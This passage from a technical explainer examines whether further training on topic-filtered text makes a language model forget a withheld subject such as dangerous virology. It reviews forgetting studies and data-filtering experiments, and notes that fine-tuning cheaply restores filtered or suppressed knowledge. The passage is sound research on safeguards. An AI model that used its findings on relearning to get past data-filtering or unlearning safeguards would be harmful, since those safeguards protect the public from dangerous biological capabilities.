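Lowering the learning rate changes which process comes first. Noise needs about $(D/\eta)^2$ steps to move a weight by a damaging distance $D$, while decay needs about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to shrink it substantially. Decay is faster when

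$$\eta<\lambda D^2$$

For $\lambda=0.1$ and a damaging distance of 0.02, the two times are equal, at 250,000 steps, when the learning rate is $4\times10^{-5}$. Nobody knows the damaging distance for a topic in a large model, and it surely varies between weights. But decay, like interference, slows only in proportion to the learning rate, so it also limits how much a low rate protects.

### When shrinking a weight changes nothing

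Weights can shrink without weakening the output, because transformers contain normalisation layers. A common kind subtracts the average of a hidden state's values from each value, then divides by their standard deviation. It turns both (1, 2, 3) and (0.5, 1, 1.5) into the same values, about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). So if decay halves all the weights that produced a hidden state, the layer cancels the change.

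Wang and Aitchison analyse networks in which this holds for all the weights together. Such a network is scale-invariant, meaning that for any positive constant $c$ and any input $x$,

$$\mathrm{net}(x;w)=\mathrm{net}\left(x;\tfrac1c\,w\right)$$

Weight decay alone can't change a scale-invariant network's output, because it shrinks all the weights by the same factor. But it can make interference and drift change the output faster. If the weights shrink to half their size and the learning rate stays the same, each update is twice as large relative to them. In such a network, this has the same effect as doubling the learning rate with the weights at full size.

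Normalisation only partly protects a transformer trained on filtered text from weight decay. The transformer's layers add their outputs to a running sum, and normalisation acts on that sum. Training on the retained text keeps the general contributions at full size while the topic's contributions shrink, so the topic's share of the sum falls. Suppose a hidden state has a general part of length 4 and a topic part of length 3 at right angles to it, giving a total length of 5. Dividing by the total gives the topic part a length of 0.60. If decay reduces the original topic part to 74 per cent of its size, its normalised length falls to 0.49, or 81 per cent of what it was. If only 5 per cent of the original part survives, about 6 per cent of the normalised length does.

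Normalisation slows the early loss a little but hardly affects the final result. The output layer comes after the last normalisation, so shrinking its rows lowers the scores directly. Normalisation layers also usually have adjustable gains, which multiply the values after the division. Decaying these gains would shrink the layers' output even when the division had cancelled the change in the weights before them. Luo and colleagues exempted the gains from decay, and Wang and Aitchison exempted the normalisation layers.

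### Using stronger decay

A developer who wants a topic to fade sooner could raise $\lambda$ during continued training. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, $\lambda = 1$ would shrink unused weights to 5 per cent of their original size in about 10,000 steps, and $\lambda = 10$ would do so in about 1,000.

Stronger decay would also damage knowledge the developer wants to keep. In the three-weight example, the general prediction settles at 1.33 when $\lambda$ is 1 and at 0.33 when it is 10, although the right answer is 2. Adam reduces this damage because it enlarges weak gradients. But with a decay of 10, a weight of 0.02 survives only if the consistent part of its gradient is about 20 per cent of the typical size, compared with 0.2 per cent at a decay of 0.1. Facts that the retained text mentions only occasionally could disappear along with the target topic. Bordt and colleagues tested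 strong decay and reported how fast the inserted questions faded, but not what other knowledge the model may have lost.

Results on ordinary training also suggest a limit to how much weight decay erases. Wang and Aitchison trained a 124-million-weight language model on a quarter, a half and all of a web text collection, with about four passes through the data each time. With more text, the decay that gave the lowest validation loss fell, while the best averaging span, measured in passes through the data, changed little. If this also holds for the largest models, developers who tune decay for quality will choose a span that grows with the amount of training text. Further training on a small fraction of that amount would then replace only a small part of the average, however large the original run was.

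Weight decay during pretraining may also affect how easily a model changes later. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), which the Kempner Institute describes in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, studies plasticity, a model's ability to adapt during later training. A model that adapts more readily might also lose a withheld topic more readily, but plasticity measures how well a model learns from new data, so it is only indirect evidence about forgetting.

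## Which knowledge fades under further training, and which lasts?

Language models do completely forget some things they have seen many times. In Bordt and colleagues' weight decay experiment, a model with 124 million weights eventually lost its whole advantage on benchmark questions it had seen 144 times. Knowledge of a broad topic might survive training on text that omits it, because the model has met the topic in far more documents and in more varied forms than a benchmark question, and because the topic shares more with the text that remains. The evidence that these differences protect the knowledge is uneven.

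### Benchmark questions that models forgot

Bordt and colleagues took questions from seven benchmarks and inserted each one, with its right answer, into the training data between 4 and 144 times. After 2.5 billion tokens of further training on ordinary text, the small model still had an advantage on these questions, however often they had been repeated. By 12.5 billion tokens, or about 100 tokens per weight, the advantage was gone.

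They repeated the test on partly pretrained OLMo checkpoints, inserting every question from four benchmarks into the training data four times. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more steps, or roughly 105 billion tokens, 87 per cent of that gain had disappeared. On two of the benchmarks, the model no longer differed significantly from one that had never seen the questions. On the other two, it was still about 2 points better.

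So a model of useful size can forget specific text while it trains on ordinary data. But a filtered continuation of one billion tokens would be about a hundredth as long as this run. Bordt and colleagues tested only exact copies of benchmark questions, and warn that random strings or other unique information may fade differently.

### Fresh text, spacing and model size

The small model forgot the questions completely only when it kept receiving new text. When Bordt and colleagues trained it repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, forgetting levelled off and some of the advantage remained. This is probably because a model predicts repeated text better each time, which leaves smaller errors to correct and so causes less interference. If so, continued training on filtered text should erase less when it repeats a small set of documents than when it runs for the same length on new ones.

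Retention also depended on when the exposures occurred. Models remembered questions best when exposures were spread across the whole training run, less well when most came near the end, and least well when most came early. Perhaps a question repeated soon after its last appearance is still easy, so the model learns little from it. Documents on a broad topic normally appear throughout pretraining, which is the most favourable pattern for retention.

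Larger models retain more. After training on the same 7 billion tokens, four exposures to a question raised the score by 5 percentage points for a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. In OLMo, the forgetting curves for the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models nearly coincided when the larger model received 5.9 times as many tokens, which is also the ratio of their sizes. If that pattern held, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about a trillion tokens to forget as much as OLMo-7B did in 105 billion, but two models are not enough to establish such a rule.

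Longer training, by contrast, reduces the gain from repeated exposures. Among the models that Bordt and colleagues trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the one with 1.6 billion parameters gained 16 points from four exposures and 43 points from 144. Bordt and Pawelczyk later repeated the experiment in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it on 210 billion tokens, about seven times as many per parameter. In that model, four exposures added about 1 point and 144 added 19. The two models also differ in design and training text, but the large contrast suggests that 144 exposures spread over a long run can have a lasting effect, while four have almost none.

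### How fast a new fact fades

An earlier study, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024), tracked forgetting step by step. The researchers wrote 120 passages about fictional people, places and governments, so that no model could already know the facts. They resumed pretraining from OLMo checkpoints and inserted 40 of the passages ten times each, once every 100 steps. Another 40 also appeared ten times, but in different words each time, and the last 40 appeared only once. After the first 1,000 steps, the models trained for 1,500 more on ordinary text.

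To test what a model had learned, they removed a short phrase from the end of a sentence and measured the log probability $\ell$ that the model gave to the missing words. Some test sentences came straight from the passage, some reworded it, and some required the model to combine facts from several sentences. The probability jumped after each exposure and then began to fall. It peaked a few steps late because of Adam's running mean. Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the gain that was left $t$ steps after the last peak:

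$$R(t)=\frac{\ell(t)-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}}-\ell_{\text{before}}}$$

This share fell roughly in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps:

$$R(t_2)-R(t_1)\approx-a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

They call the relationship a power law, although a power law is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. For exact sentences that OLMo-7B had seen ten times, $a$ was 0.25 at the 500-billion-token checkpoint. The model therefore lost a quarter of the original gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000, so forgetting was fast at first and then slowed greatly.

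If the line continued, it would reach zero after about 25,000 steps. At a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens of training, forgetting was slower. The line would reach zero after about 93,000 steps, with 11 per cent of the gain left at step 25,000. The OLMo-7B checkpoint that Bordt and colleagues used lies between the two, at about 1.3 trillion tokens, and had 13 per cent of its gain left after 25,000 steps. The agreement may be partly luck, since one study measured the probability of invented facts and the other measured accuracy on benchmark questions. Still, it makes it more believable to extrapolate from Chang and colleagues' observations, which covered only the first 1,500 steps.

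The later checkpoint forgot more slowly, but its learning rate was less than half that of the earlier one. When Chang and colleagues gave all the checkpoints the same constant rate, the difference in forgetting disappeared, so longer training had not caused it.

Their results also imply that a model may never learn a rare fact, because it loses the gain from one exposure before the next. Four exposures spread over the 100,000 steps that Bordt and Pawelczyk used would be about 25,000 steps apart, so it is not surprising that the model retained so little from them. In another part of the same run, they checked every 1,000 steps how well the model knew some invented facts and adjusted how often those facts appeared. This kept the model's knowledge close to a rising target, and by the end it answered 25 per cent of questions about the facts correctly without examples. A model can build up knowledge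 from many small gains if the exposures come often enough, as they do for most of a well-covered subject.

### Smaller batches

OLMo-7B forgot faster when Chang and colleagues reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128. At the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the line for exact sentences reached zero after about 2.8 billion tokens, compared with 105 billion for the full batch. That is a factor of 37, but the smaller batch takes 16 times as many steps to get through the same text. Measured in steps, the gain lasted for about 10,800 with the smaller batch and 25,000 with the full batch, a factor of only 2.3. Chang and colleagues also restarted the optimizer's running averages for the small-batch runs, which made the first steps unstable and may account for some of the remaining difference.

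Smaller batches do not seem to cause extra forgetting in every kind of training. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that in supervised fine-tuning, below the learning rate at which performance collapsed, models trained with smaller batches usually learned the new task at least as well without forgetting more. It tested broad abilities such as coding and mathematics, which a model builds up throughout pretraining, whereas Chang and colleagues tracked facts learned at most a few thousand steps earlier. Older and broader knowledge may be less sensitive to batch size, but the two kinds of training differ in too many other ways to be sure.

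### Does variety protect knowledge?

People write about a real topic in many different ways, which might make knowledge of it more durable. The table shows how fast OLMo-7B forgot passages it had seen ten times in the same words and passages it had seen in ten different wordings. The numbers are values of $a$ at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, and higher values mean faster forgetting.

| Test sentences | Same words, batch of 2,048 | Reworded, batch of 2,048 | Same words, batch of 128 | Reworded, batch of 128 |
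|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Combining several facts | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

With the larger batch, rewording slowed forgetting a little, but with the smaller batch it had no effect or a slightly negative one. It did not help OLMo-1B at the same stage either. The advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because $R$ measures what remains as a share of the peak. Identical passages produced a higher peak and then a steeper fall, but the two groups ended with similar gains. The higher peak makes the same final level look like more forgetting.

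More recent work suggests that a model learns more from new explanations of a text than from paraphrases of it. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 36 research papers, court opinions and medical case reports that OLMo 2 had never seen. They trained the model for 100 consecutive steps on the originals, on nine paraphrases of each, or on blog posts, textbook passages and question-and-answer pages that explained the same content. Every version used the same number of tokens.

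In a test that closely followed the model's original pretraining, with 1,024 sequences per batch, the 7-billion-parameter model initially scored 34.3 per cent on multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents. Repeating the original documents raised the score to 37.2 per cent, and adding the paraphrases raised it to 37.5, while training on the explanations alone raised it to 42.3. On questions that required inference, the model started at 41.3 per cent. Its score stayed within a point of that after training on the originals and paraphrases, but rose to 50.9 after training on the explanations.

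Lee and colleagues also found that paraphrases helped mainly with small batches, where repeated training on the original text soon caused overfitting. The table shows the opposite pattern, with rewording helping only with the large batch. But Lee and colleagues measured how much a model learns from 100 exposures in a row, while Chang and colleagues measured how much it keeps afterwards. Lee and colleagues did not then train their models without the documents, so it is still an inference that richer explanations make knowledge last longer.

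Knowledge learned from varied text isn't more robust in every respect, since it can be easier to remove on purpose. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that unlearning methods worked better on facts a model had learned from several paraphrases than on facts learned from a single description. Those methods train directly on the unwanted material, so this does not mean that such facts would also fade sooner when a model is trained on filtered text.

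### A sentence seen four times and a subject met in thousands of documents

The line that Chang and colleagues fitted gives a rough idea of how much the number of exposures matters. For exact sentences at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, it is approximately

$$R(t)=0.25\,\log_{10}\frac{25{,}000}{t}$$

with a maximum of 1 in the first few steps. Suppose a model sees a sentence four times in quick succession and then never again. Suppose also that a central fact of some subject, such as that viruses reproduce inside cells, appears in 5,000 documents spread evenly over 300,000 steps, or one every 60 steps, before a filter removes the subject. If each exposure adds the same gain and every gain fades along the line, we can add up what is left. One unit in the table is the gain from a single exposure.

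| Steps since the last exposure | Sentence seen four times | Fact in 5,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 46 |
| 240 (about 1 billion tokens) | 2.0 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 11 |
| 25,000 | 0 | 0 |

After a billion tokens of filtered text, the sentence has lost half its gain and the central fact only about 6 per cent. The fact starts higher, but it also fades more slowly in proportion, because most of its gain comes from documents the model read thousands of steps earlier and has already been through the fast part of forgetting. Only about 417 of the 5,000 documents still contribute when the filter starts, because the model read the rest more than 25,000 steps earlier. In this calculation, how often the documents appeared towards the end of training therefore matters more than their total number.

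The assumption that gains add up has some support. Chang and colleagues found that each exposure raised the log probability by a fairly constant amount, apart from a larger gain the first time. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so a well-known fact would stop gaining long before 46 units. The fitted line also describes facts seen ten times, and a fact seen only once may fade faster. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of spacing that Bordt and colleagues found.

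The zeros in the last row follow from the assumption that each gain disappears after 25,000 steps. By this calculation, more exposures delay forgetting but do not prevent it. If knowledge of a subject lasts longer than that, either the retained text must be maintaining it or the line must flatten out.

### Links to other knowledge

Experiments that train a model on one type of fact after another show that its existing knowledge affects how well it retains new knowledge. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained the language models BERT and GPT-2 on 23 types of fact, such as birthplaces and official languages, with 10,000 facts of each type in five wordings. The models learned all the facts of one type before moving on to the next, and went through the cycle repeatedly.

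Models that started from random weights forgot each type of fact almost as soon as they began training on the next, and repetition hardly helped. Their remaining accuracy on earlier types depended mostly on whether the latest type had similar answers. Pretrained models of the same size also forgot at first, but they retained more with every cycle and eventually retained all the types. To find out when this ability appears, Cao and colleagues pretrained a BERT model for 1.5 million steps and repeated the test on checkpoints along the way. By step 80,000, the model had begun to retain facts from one cycle to the next, and longer pretraining increased how much it could retain.

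These results help explain why McCloskey and Cohen's tiny network is a poor guide to a modern language model. They are weaker evidence about withheld topics, because every type of fact reappeared in the next cycle. BERT's pretraining text also included Wikipedia, which states many such facts, so the pretrained models may have been recalling some of them rather than retaining new ones.

Links between subjects do not always protect knowledge. A pretrained model that had learned countries' official languages forgot more of them after learning people's native and working languages than after learning occupations and record labels. Filtered text on neighbouring subjects might therefore damage knowledge of a missing topic's details more than unrelated text would. A page on bacterial diseases, for example, resembles one on viral diseases but gives different names and treatments.

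The variety of the new material also mattered. Recall of an earlier type of fact sometimes collapsed after the model learned a type with very few possible answers, such as the seven continents, then recovered as soon as the model learned something else. This suggests that the earlier facts were suppressed rather than lost. When Cao and colleagues mixed up to eight types of fact together, these collapses became rarer and shallower. This matches the contrast Palit and colleagues found between narrow and varied answers, and ordinary filtered text is also varied.

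### What the retained text keeps in use

Knowledge of a broad topic may last longer than the 25,000 steps in the calculation because text on related subjects keeps training the features those subjects share with the topic, which also protects those features from weight decay. Exposures to an inserted benchmark question, however, mainly add a preference for one particular answer, since the model could already read the question, and other documents would not be expected to reinforce that preference.

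Marek and colleagues provide some support for this idea. They conclude that forgetting during fine-tuning comes from changes in a model's predictions on its pretraining text, and that continuing to train on such text greatly reduces it. Filtered text is most of the original pretraining text, so training on it should preserve the shared features. But Marek and colleagues measured forgetting on the kind of text they kept, not on a subject they had left out, and mostly in models with at most 46 million parameters.

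But knowledge may last even without shared features. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that their model memorised strings of rare tokens more readily than random strings or strings generated by a model. Perhaps other text interferes less with these strings because it has so little in common with them. The researchers measured memorisation at the end of pretraining, and didn't separate how well the model had learned the strings from how slowly it forgot them.

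The number of exposures has the best direct evidence as a reason why knowledge of a topic outlasts memory of a single sentence, although that evidence covers only individual questions and facts. Direct tests of paraphrasing found small and inconsistent effects on forgetting. Cao and colleagues tested links between types of fact, but measured only the harm they cause. The idea that the retained text preserves a topic by using the same features is an inference from linear models and from the differences between these experiments. A direct test would withhold two topics that had appeared equally often in pretraining, one closely connected to the remaining text and one isolated from it, and compare how much knowledge of each survived after tens of thousands of training steps.

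## How far does the result differ from a model that never saw the topic?

Measuring what a filtered continuation leaves behind takes three models that differ only in their training text. Divide training into two stages, and let $S(a,b)$ be a model's score on the target topic after both, where $a$ and $b$ are U for unfiltered text or F for filtered text. Filtering from scratch lowers the score by

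$$S(U,U)-S(F,F)=\big[S(U,U)-S(U,F)\big]+\big[S(U,F)-S(F,F)\big]$$

The first bracket is the late effect, the loss from withholding the topic in the second stage alone. The second is the residue, the knowledge that a model keeps from the first stage despite filtering in the second, and that filtering from the start would have prevented. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the network still recognised the class left out of its later training, so nearly all of the difference was residue. Researchers have published $S(U,U)$ and $S(F,F)$ for large language models, but comparisons that include $S(U,F)$ seem to be scarce.

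### Filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues drew their list of terms from research papers on subjects such as viral genetics and the history of bioterrorism. They kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40 per cent of its occurrences in biology papers. On labelled test documents, the list caught about 98 per cent of the relevant ones, but roughly half of what it flagged was about something else. The filtered models were therefore also trained without much ordinary biology text.

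Training had two stages. The first used 500 billion tokens of web text. The second, called annealing, raised the learning rate again and used 50 billion tokens, half of them new web text and the rest mostly academic papers, Wikipedia and instructions paired with answers. The strict filter removed every document that the list flagged. A two-step filter used a classifier to check those documents and restored the ones classified as harmless.

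The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two versions of the same test. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on either version. The multiple-choice version leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the completion version, the model is not shown the options side by side, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability after the question.

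| Filter in first stage | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 |
| Strict | Strict | 35.37 | 24.44 |
| Strict | Two-step | 33.99 | 26.77 |
| Two-step | Two-step | 35.25 | 25.74 |
| Two-step | Strict | 36.75 | 25.19 |

Training from scratch on strictly filtered data lowered the model's score by 7.6 points on multiple choice and by 11.9 points on completion, where the score fell to chance. The multiple-choice score stayed about 10 points above chance, perhaps because general biology knowledge and patterns in the options still help the model choose answers. Unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. When O'Brien and colleagues trained one of each on nearly 100,000 other multiple-choice questions, both scores rose by about 2 points and the gap stayed just under 10 points.

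### The combination nobody tested

*Deep Ignorance* does not give $S(U,F)$, because no row in the table has an unfiltered first stage followed by filtered annealing. The closest is the last row, where the first stage included some documents that the strict filter would have removed, but annealing included none. That model scored 1.4 points higher on multiple choice and 0.8 higher on completion than the model with strict filtering throughout. Both differences are smaller than the sampling error of a single score, which is about 1.6 points for the 868 multiple-choice questions and 1.3 for the 1,076 completion questions. The classifier had also judged most of the extra documents harmless, so the model had little target knowledge to retain through annealing.

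The missing experiment is to anneal the unfiltered checkpoint from the end of the first stage on filtered text. O'Brien and colleagues released that checkpoint, so anyone with enough computing power could run the experiment. It would take about 1,400 GPU-hours if compute is proportional to tokens.

The result is hard to predict. Annealing lasted 11,921 steps, with a learning rate that fell from $3\times10^{-4}$ to zero along a cosine curve. A weight decay of 0.1 would leave about 84 per cent of an unused weight, which suggests that much of the prior knowledge would remain. But noise would move a weight by about 0.02, as far as it did over the whole bilingual run in which Luo and colleagues' small model lost its French. If a model with 6.9 billion weights were as sensitive to that movement, most of the remaining knowledge could disappear.

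Such an experiment should also compare the model with the unfiltered and fully filtered models after the same amount of annealing, rather than with the checkpoint it started from. The instruction examples in annealing make a model better at answering test questions, and O'Brien and colleagues included extra scientific text partly to raise the unfiltered model's score on this benchmark. A model could therefore lose facts about the topic during filtered annealing and still score higher than its starting checkpoint.

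### Passages inserted for only part of the training

Researchers have come closer to measuring what remains of individual passages. *Hubble* (2025) is a set of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on the same English text with and without inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. Experiments with six more models, which received the inserted text in different phases of pretraining, showed that a model can forget such text if it stops appearing. The paper therefore recommends placing sensitive text early in training.

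*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) describes an older experiment in which a model was trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, with planted strings that stopped appearing after 50,000 steps. The paper measures memory by exposure, where each extra point means a string is about twice as easy to guess. Exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the next 10,000 steps and to about 2 after another 40,000, only slightly above the level for strings the model had never seen.

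Luo and colleagues' bilingual model is the closest comparison for knowledge broader than a single passage. It retained little French by the relearning test, but the model was small, and French made up half of its training text, a larger share than any single topic has in a large model's training text.

### Editing a stretch of the training run

Nadkarni and colleagues describe a more controlled way to withhold documents. It requires a series of checkpoints, the optimizer's state at each one, and the exact text used for training between them. To study how a model learned that Paris is the capital of France, for example, a researcher picks a stretch of training after which the model gets this fact right. The researcher then finds the documents in that stretch that mention both Paris and France, and edits or replaces them so that the two names no longer occur together. Training resumes from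 the checkpoint just before the stretch, with the same optimizer state and the other documents unchanged. Any difference between the retrained model and the original checkpoint at the end of the stretch comes from the edits or from randomness in the retraining.

They applied the recipe to three kinds of behaviour. For facts, they edited documents where the subject and answer occurred together. For gender bias, they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned particular professions. For exam questions, where no single pair of words identifies the relevant text, they used search methods to find the documents. The results supported earlier observations that models learn facts from words that occur together, but current methods of finding relevant documents did not fully explain the models' abilities or biases.

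In the notation above, the recipe measures the late effect. Both versions of the model share all training before the checkpoint, so the comparison leaves out anything they had already learned by then. If the difference is small, the search may have missed relevant documents, since a text can teach a fact without using the expected words, or earlier documents may already have taught the fact. Researchers can reduce the problem of earlier learning by selecting only facts that the model got wrong at the earlier checkpoint and right at the later one. They can also start from an earlier checkpoint and edit a longer stretch of training, though this takes more compute. Starting from random weights and editing the whole run would amount to filtering from scratch.

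### When the order is reversed

The timing of a change to the training text can matter as well as its content. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on text judged safe. For the others, they added safety text from the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens or after 60 per cent. This text consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and examples of refusals. In some versions, they also marked harmful passages with a special tag.

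With ordinary text generation, the models that added safety text after 20 or 60 per cent of training were the least likely to complete harmful requests, and the model trained only on safe text was the most likely. This shows that adding safety text to a filtered run helped, but not that filtering made the safe-text model less safe, because no model trained on unfiltered text throughout. The study also did not test filtered continuation, because no model switched from unfiltered to filtered text during training.

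Even the effect of timing is hard to separate from the effect of quantity. The model that began at 20 per cent had safety text available for 480 billion tokens of training, compared with 240 billion for the one that began at 60 per cent. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety text did not consistently make models safer, which suggests that timing has an effect of its own. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, look more like an effect of quantity. They were 12.7 per cent when the added text began at once, 10.0 when it began at 20 per cent, 5.8 when it began at 60 per cent and 6.0 with no added text.

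The study also concerns a tendency to comply with harmful requests, which a model can learn without learning particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge found in few documents but less well against general tendencies. If so, results on the timing of safety text may be a poor guide to how long a model retains knowledge of virology.

### How ignorant is a model filtered from scratch?

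The size of the residue depends on the filter and the old model, since a filter that misses text on the topic raises $S(F,F)$. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text while filtering out medical content. In some runs, they removed whole medical documents. In others, they replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder and excluded them from the loss, which also filtered medical passages in documents about other subjects.

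At the largest size, the model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. When tokens were removed instead of whole documents, the filtered model only matched an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. So a model trained without documents on a topic may still have learned a fair amount about it from scattered passages in the remaining documents. If a model that already knows the topic is trained further on filtered text, those same passages could help maintain its knowledge.

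Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal response to the unwanted material. After RMU, the model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did, but its loss fell steeply as soon as they fine-tuned it on medical papers. At 1.8 billion parameters, it reached the unfiltered model's loss with 13 times fewer tokens than the model trained with token removal, but only 1.5 times fewer than the model trained with document filtering. Poor performance before relearning therefore did not reliably show how much knowledge remained.

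*Deep Ignorance* also reports that fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, quickly undid the safeguards added by circuit breaking, although the text was not about the dangerous biology. The filtered models' scores did not change. Further training on general text can thus make suppressed knowledge easier to reach, so a developer who suppressed a topic and then continued training on filtered text might undo the suppression.

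Experiments with protein models measure how fast a model can learn a withheld subject for the first time. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict hidden parts of protein sequences. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The gap grew with model size, and at the two largest sizes it was still growing when training stopped.

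Yet fine-tuning on the withheld viral proteins closed the gap in prediction loss within 1.4 billion tokens for models of every size, compared with about 315 billion tokens in pretraining. For the largest model, this cost less than 80 dollars. The models had not been trained on any viral proteins before, so their training on other proteins must have helped them learn the new ones quickly.

Maiwald and colleagues note that the 10,000 steps of relearning in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost only about 50 dollars in computing. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suitable documents may be harder to obtain than computing time, but most of the data for proteins are public.

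Another protein experiment shows why the comparison model needs the same further training. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest models on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. The filtered model's average correlation with the measurements for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. But the unfiltered model also improved, so the gap between them narrowed only from about 0.116 to about 0.091. Each model comes from a single pretraining run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

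### What to conclude if nothing changes

Suppose a developer continues training a model on filtered text, and the model then scores the same on the topic as one trained further on unfiltered text. This means the effect of filtering late in training was too small for the test to detect at that learning rate and over that number of steps. The result shows the developer that withholding the topic for that long is not a safeguard.

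Even if filtering only the late stage of training has no measurable effect, filtering from scratch might still have one. *Deep Ignorance* did not test a model with unfiltered pretraining and filtered annealing. If such a model had scored 42 per cent on the paper's multiple-choice test, the effect of late filtering would be about 1 point, well within sampling error, while filtering from scratch lowers the score by 7.6 points. Late filtering could also show no effect because related text taught the model everything the test measured, in which case filtering from scratch would make no difference either. Telling these cases apart requires a model filtered from scratch.

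Text that made a model behave badly may have had its effect long before the checkpoint from which a researcher continues training. If the researcher then trains without that text and sees no improvement, they could wrongly conclude that the text was harmless. Tice and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering out text about AI from the start of training.

A fall in the score is more informative. If the residue cannot be negative, the late effect is at most the full effect of filtering from scratch, so the fall gives a lower bound on that full effect. Interference can break this assumption by making a model's answers worse than those of a model that never saw the topic, as RMU did deliberately for medical text. Retraining both models on the same topic documents and comparing how fast their scores rise would help to detect this interference.

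## Why does adding documents imitate training from scratch better than withholding them?

Training changes a model most where its predictions are worst. Adding pages on an unfamiliar topic to the training text produces strong gradients because the model predicts many of their words badly. If a familiar topic is left out, the loss contains no term for it, however much knowledge of it the model retains.

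### The push from an unfamiliar fact

By the softmax formula, training pushes the right token's score up with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If an inserted page states a fact the model hasn't learned, and the right token has a probability of 0.001, the push is 0.999, almost the maximum. A withheld page gives no push, and training on the recipe that never mentioned viruses pushed the score of "virus" down with a strength of only one millionth.

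Adam reduces this contrast in the output layer, where it enlarges faint, steady gradients. But the recipe can only make "virus" a little less likely in general, whereas an inserted page on virology teaches the model which word belongs in a particular context. It does so by also changing the layers below the output, through the hidden state $h$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\sum_j p_j w_j-w_y$$

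Training moves $h$ towards the right token's row $w_y$ and away from the average of all the rows, weighted by their current probabilities.

The push on the right token's score weakens as the model learns. Suppose that each step raises the score by a tenth of $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, and that the remaining probability is spread thinly over many other tokens. Then $p$ climbs from 0.001 to 0.5 in about 80 steps and to 0.9 in about 180, but takes about 1,100 to reach 0.99. Adding documents therefore closes a large gap quickly but changes little if the model already predicts their content well.

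### The three-weight example in reverse

In the three-weight model, the right answer for both inputs is 2, and training from zero on the general example alone ended at weights (1, 1, 0). The table shows what happens if we start from those weights and train on the topic example, alone or with the general one.

| Training | Final weights | General prediction | Topic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General example only, from zero | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
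| Then both examples | (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) | 2 | 2 |
| Then the topic example only | (1, 3/2, 1/2) | 2.5 | 2 |
| Both examples, from zero | (2/3, 4/3, 2/3) | 2 | 2 |

Adding the topic example while keeping the general one produces exactly the same weights as training on both from zero. Adding the topic example alone also teaches the right topic answer, but it makes the general prediction wrong because both inputs use the second weight. Replaying the general example corrects this error as it arises. With a learning rate of 0.1 and both examples in every step, the general prediction rises to 2.21 after five steps and then falls back towards 2.

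Let $S(a,b)$ be a model's score after two stages of training, each filtered (F) or unfiltered (U). If the score is the topic prediction, the true effect of the topic example is $S(U,U)-S(F,F)=2-1=1$. Withholding the example in the second stage gives an estimate of $S(U,U)-S(U,F)=2-2=0$, which misses the effect. Inserting it in the second stage gives $S(F,U)-S(F,F)=2-1=1$, which is correct.

### The general linear case

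Let $X$ hold the retained inputs, as before, and let $A$ hold the retained inputs and the topic inputs together. $P_X$ and $P_A$ are the corresponding projections. Starting from a checkpoint $w_0$, gradient descent on all of $A$ ends at

$$w_{\text{ins}}=(I-P_A)\,w_0+P_A\,w_{\text{fit}}$$

where $w_{\text{fit}}$ now answers every example in $A$ correctly. A checkpoint trained from zero on filtered data is a weighted sum of retained inputs. $A$ contains all of those inputs, so $P_A w_0=w_0$ and the first term vanishes. What remains, $P_A w_{\text{fit}}$, is where training from zero on everything ends.

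The same result holds if both runs start from the same random weights $w_{\text{init}}$ instead of zero. The filtered checkpoint then equals $w_{\text{init}}$ plus a sum of retained inputs. The factor $I-P_A$ removes that sum and leaves $(I-P_A)\,w_{\text{init}}$, which is also what remains of the random start after training on everything at once. This holds even if the checkpoint hasn't finished its filtered training.

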